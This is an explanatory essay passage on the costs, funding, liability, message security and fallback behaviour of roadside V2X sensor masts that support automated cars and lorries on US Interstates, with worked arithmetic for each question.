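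A lorry on Interstate 10 from Los Angeles to Jacksonville crosses eight states. If each state independently has a 90% chance of keeping its equipment funded and up to date, the chance that all eight do is 43%. The lorry also needs all eight to send messages it can read. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Transportation still needed to write a testable definition of what it means for V2X systems to work together.

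### Taxes, tolls and private operators

The simplest way to pay is through taxes. The middle scheme would cost about $4.6 billion a year, counting upkeep and a twentieth of the construction cost. Spread over all American driving, this is about 0.14 cents a mile, or 3.5 cents on a gallon of petrol for a car that does 25 miles to the gallon. That is modest, but Congress has kept the federal petrol tax at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993.

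Electric car owners pay no petrol tax on their driving. The House bill would charge them $130 a year and plug-in hybrid owners $35, the first such federal fees. ASCE (2026) notes that the fees might struggle to get the 60 votes needed in the Senate. ForConstructionPros expects them to raise less than $10 billion a year, far too little to close the existing gap in the Highway Trust Fund, the main source of federal road money. The bill would also continue trials of per-mile charges, which could eventually let a state charge more for miles driven on equipped roads.

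Charging only the vehicles that use the equipment seems fairer, but the toll would be highest at the start, when few vehicles share the cost and the equipment is least useful. The middle scheme costs half a cent per mile driven on the Interstates, which comes to $1.20 for the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston if all vehicles pay. If only 5% of vehicles pay, each pays 10 cents a mile, or $24 for the trip. A haulier might still pay 10 cents a mile if the equipment let it run a lorry without a driver, because a driver's pay is several times that. But Aurora's lorries already drive from Dallas to Houston without the equipment.

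Federal law also generally prohibits tolls on existing free Interstate lanes, with exceptions such as newly built lanes. A fee for data might avoid the ban, since anyone could still use the lane without paying.

A private company could build the system in return for the right to collect the fees. This would spare the state the initial cost and give the operator a reason to keep the sensors working. But the company would have to forecast demand over decades. In 2006 Indiana leased its toll road to a private operator for 75 years for $3.8 billion, and the operator went bankrupt in 2014 after traffic fell short of its forecasts. That road already had paying customers, whereas an operator of roadside sensors would have to predict what carmakers will build. Chinese carmakers have been reluctant to subscribe even to a network that already exists.

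### When roadside sensors are cheaper than sensors in cars

The cost of roadside sensors depends on the length of the road, and the cost of on-board sensors depends on the number of vehicles. If *C* is the yearly cost of equipping a road, *N* the number of vehicles that use the equipment and *s* the amount each one saves per year by carrying fewer sensors, the road is the cheaper place for them when

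*N* × *s* > *C*.

If the masts let a carmaker leave out $2,000 of sensors from a car that lasts ten years, *s* is $200. With *C* at $4.6 billion, the scheme then breaks even at 23 million vehicles, about 8% of those on American roads. But the carmaker can leave the sensors out only if the car never needs them elsewhere, and three quarters of driving takes place away from the Interstates. For a private car that also drives itself on ordinary streets, *s* is close to zero, so the scheme cannot break even however many such cars use it.

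The saving is more realistic for lorries that stay on one route. At the middle scheme's average cost, 240 miles of Interstate would cost about $23 million a year. If each lorry saved $10,000 a year, it would take about 2,300 lorries to cover that cost, more than ten times as many as Aurora planned to have by the end of 2026. Roadside sensors therefore make the most economic sense where many vehicles stay on a short stretch of road, as in a port or a car factory.

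### Who is liable?

If a mast fails to report a broken-down car and an automated lorry relying on the mast hits the car, the victim could blame the state that owns the mast, the contractor that maintains it, the supplier of the detection software or the company that built the lorry's driving system. The liability model from 2018 divides blame among them by how likely each is to be at fault, but a court would want to know what each component did in the seconds before the crash, so both the road and the lorry would need to keep accurate, tamper-proof records of every message.

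The parties also face unequal risks. People can sue an American state only as far as its laws allow, and many states limit the damages. Texas, for example, caps them at $250,000 per injured person. The victim's lawyers would therefore have good reason to pursue the lorry's operator or manufacturer, even if the mast was mostly at fault.

A carmaker that expects to pay for the state's mistakes will probably treat messages from the road only as advice. The car would then need its own sensors to stay safe when the advice is wrong. A private operator could instead guarantee the data, insure the guarantee and include the premium in its fee. Insurers have little experience on which to base that premium, and the guarantee would be most expensive in snow and at complicated interchanges, where the data would be most useful.

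### Forged and stale messages

Anyone with a suitable radio could try to announce a closed lane that is open. Digital signatures make this much harder. They work as follows:

1. A trusted authority checks a roadside unit and issues it a *certificate*, a digital document that lists the kinds of message the unit may send.
2. The unit signs each message with a secret key, which only it holds.
3. The car uses the certificate to check that the signature is genuine, that nobody has altered the message and that the unit has permission to send it.
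4. The car checks the time and place in the message, and ignores it if any check fails.

The third step blocks messages forged without a key, and the fourth blocks replays of genuine messages, such as a "lane open" message that someone records in the morning and sends again at night, after a crew has closed the lane.

A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether it is true. If a crew moves its cones and forgets to update the system, the unit will keep broadcasting fresh, correctly signed messages about the old layout. A camera knocked out of position or a hacked unit can also produce false messages that pass every check. The authority can cancel the unit's certificate once it discovers the fault, but cars will accept the unit's messages until they download the list of cancelled certificates. An average mile of Interstate carries 48,000 vehicles a day. If a fifth of them had receivers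 and a cancellation took a day to reach them, about 9,600 could act on false messages.

If a car uses messages only to add hazards to those its own sensors detect, a false "all clear" does no harm, but false hazards would still cause trouble. Suppose each mast reports one false hazard a month and takes a minute to withdraw it. A car that passes a mast every 300 metres would meet a false hazard about every 8,000 miles. If it braked hard each time, it would do so about 65 times in the distance a human driver covers between reported crashes. Slowing gently and looking would be better, but the car would then need sensors good enough to check whether the hazard is real.

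The U.S. Department of Transportation made security a principle of its plan, but in 2024 it had still only promised a testable definition of a secure system. The House bill would order GAO to study the physical and cyber weaknesses of road technology, including foreign-made devices. It would also bar the department from funding lidar from certain foreign countries. The ban, probably aimed mainly at China, has an exception for transport safety. If that exception didn't cover roadside masts, the ban could raise their price.

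### What the car must do when the road goes silent

Signing messages does not stop a jammer from drowning them in noise. A power cut also blocks messages, and it can shut down many masts at once, just as one darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Storms are a particular problem because they cut power when the weather is already making driving hard. Batteries on the masts would help, and the House bill would let states use federal money for backup power in traffic management systems.

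Suppose a car has cheap sensors that detect obstacles reliably up to 50 metres away, and relies on masts for anything further. If it responds within half a second and brakes firmly, it needs about 44 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it can drive at that speed without the masts. At 70 mph it needs almost 100 metres. If messages from the masts stop arriving, it has to slow down, and gentle braking from 70 to 45 mph takes nearly six seconds and 140 metres. This is manageable if the last message showed a clear road for the next 300 metres and nothing has moved into it since, but the car is then doing 45 mph in traffic doing 70.

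Throughout this time, the car must follow its lane, keep its distance and brake for any obstacle it detects. To reach the shoulder when it has to stop, it also needs side sensors, a computer to plan the move, and steering and brakes that still work after a fault. The masts let it leave out a long-range sensor and perhaps some computing power. A car that also drives itself on roads without masts can leave out even less.

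Supporters can reply that a better reason for roadside sensors than saving equipment is that they can detect what a lorry hides from the car. The U.S. Department of Transportation makes a similar case for direct messages, which can alert a vehicle to others around a corner or in dense fog. It also cites a pilot in Tampa, Florida, in which V2X and pedestrian warnings prevented an estimated 21 potential crashes. An estimate of crashes that might have happened is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. An extra radar on the car would work on every road, but the lorry would still block its view.

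Masts used this way are an extra expense that improved safety has to justify. About 4,800 people a year die on the Interstates. If we generously assume that a tenth of those deaths involve something a mast could reveal in time, and that every vehicle can receive and act on the warning, the middle scheme would prevent 480 deaths a year at a cost of about $9.6 million each. The department values preventing a death at around $13 million when it assesses projects, so the scheme would be worth building even without counting injuries and delays. If only 20% of vehicles had receivers, it would prevent 96 deaths a year at about $48 million each.
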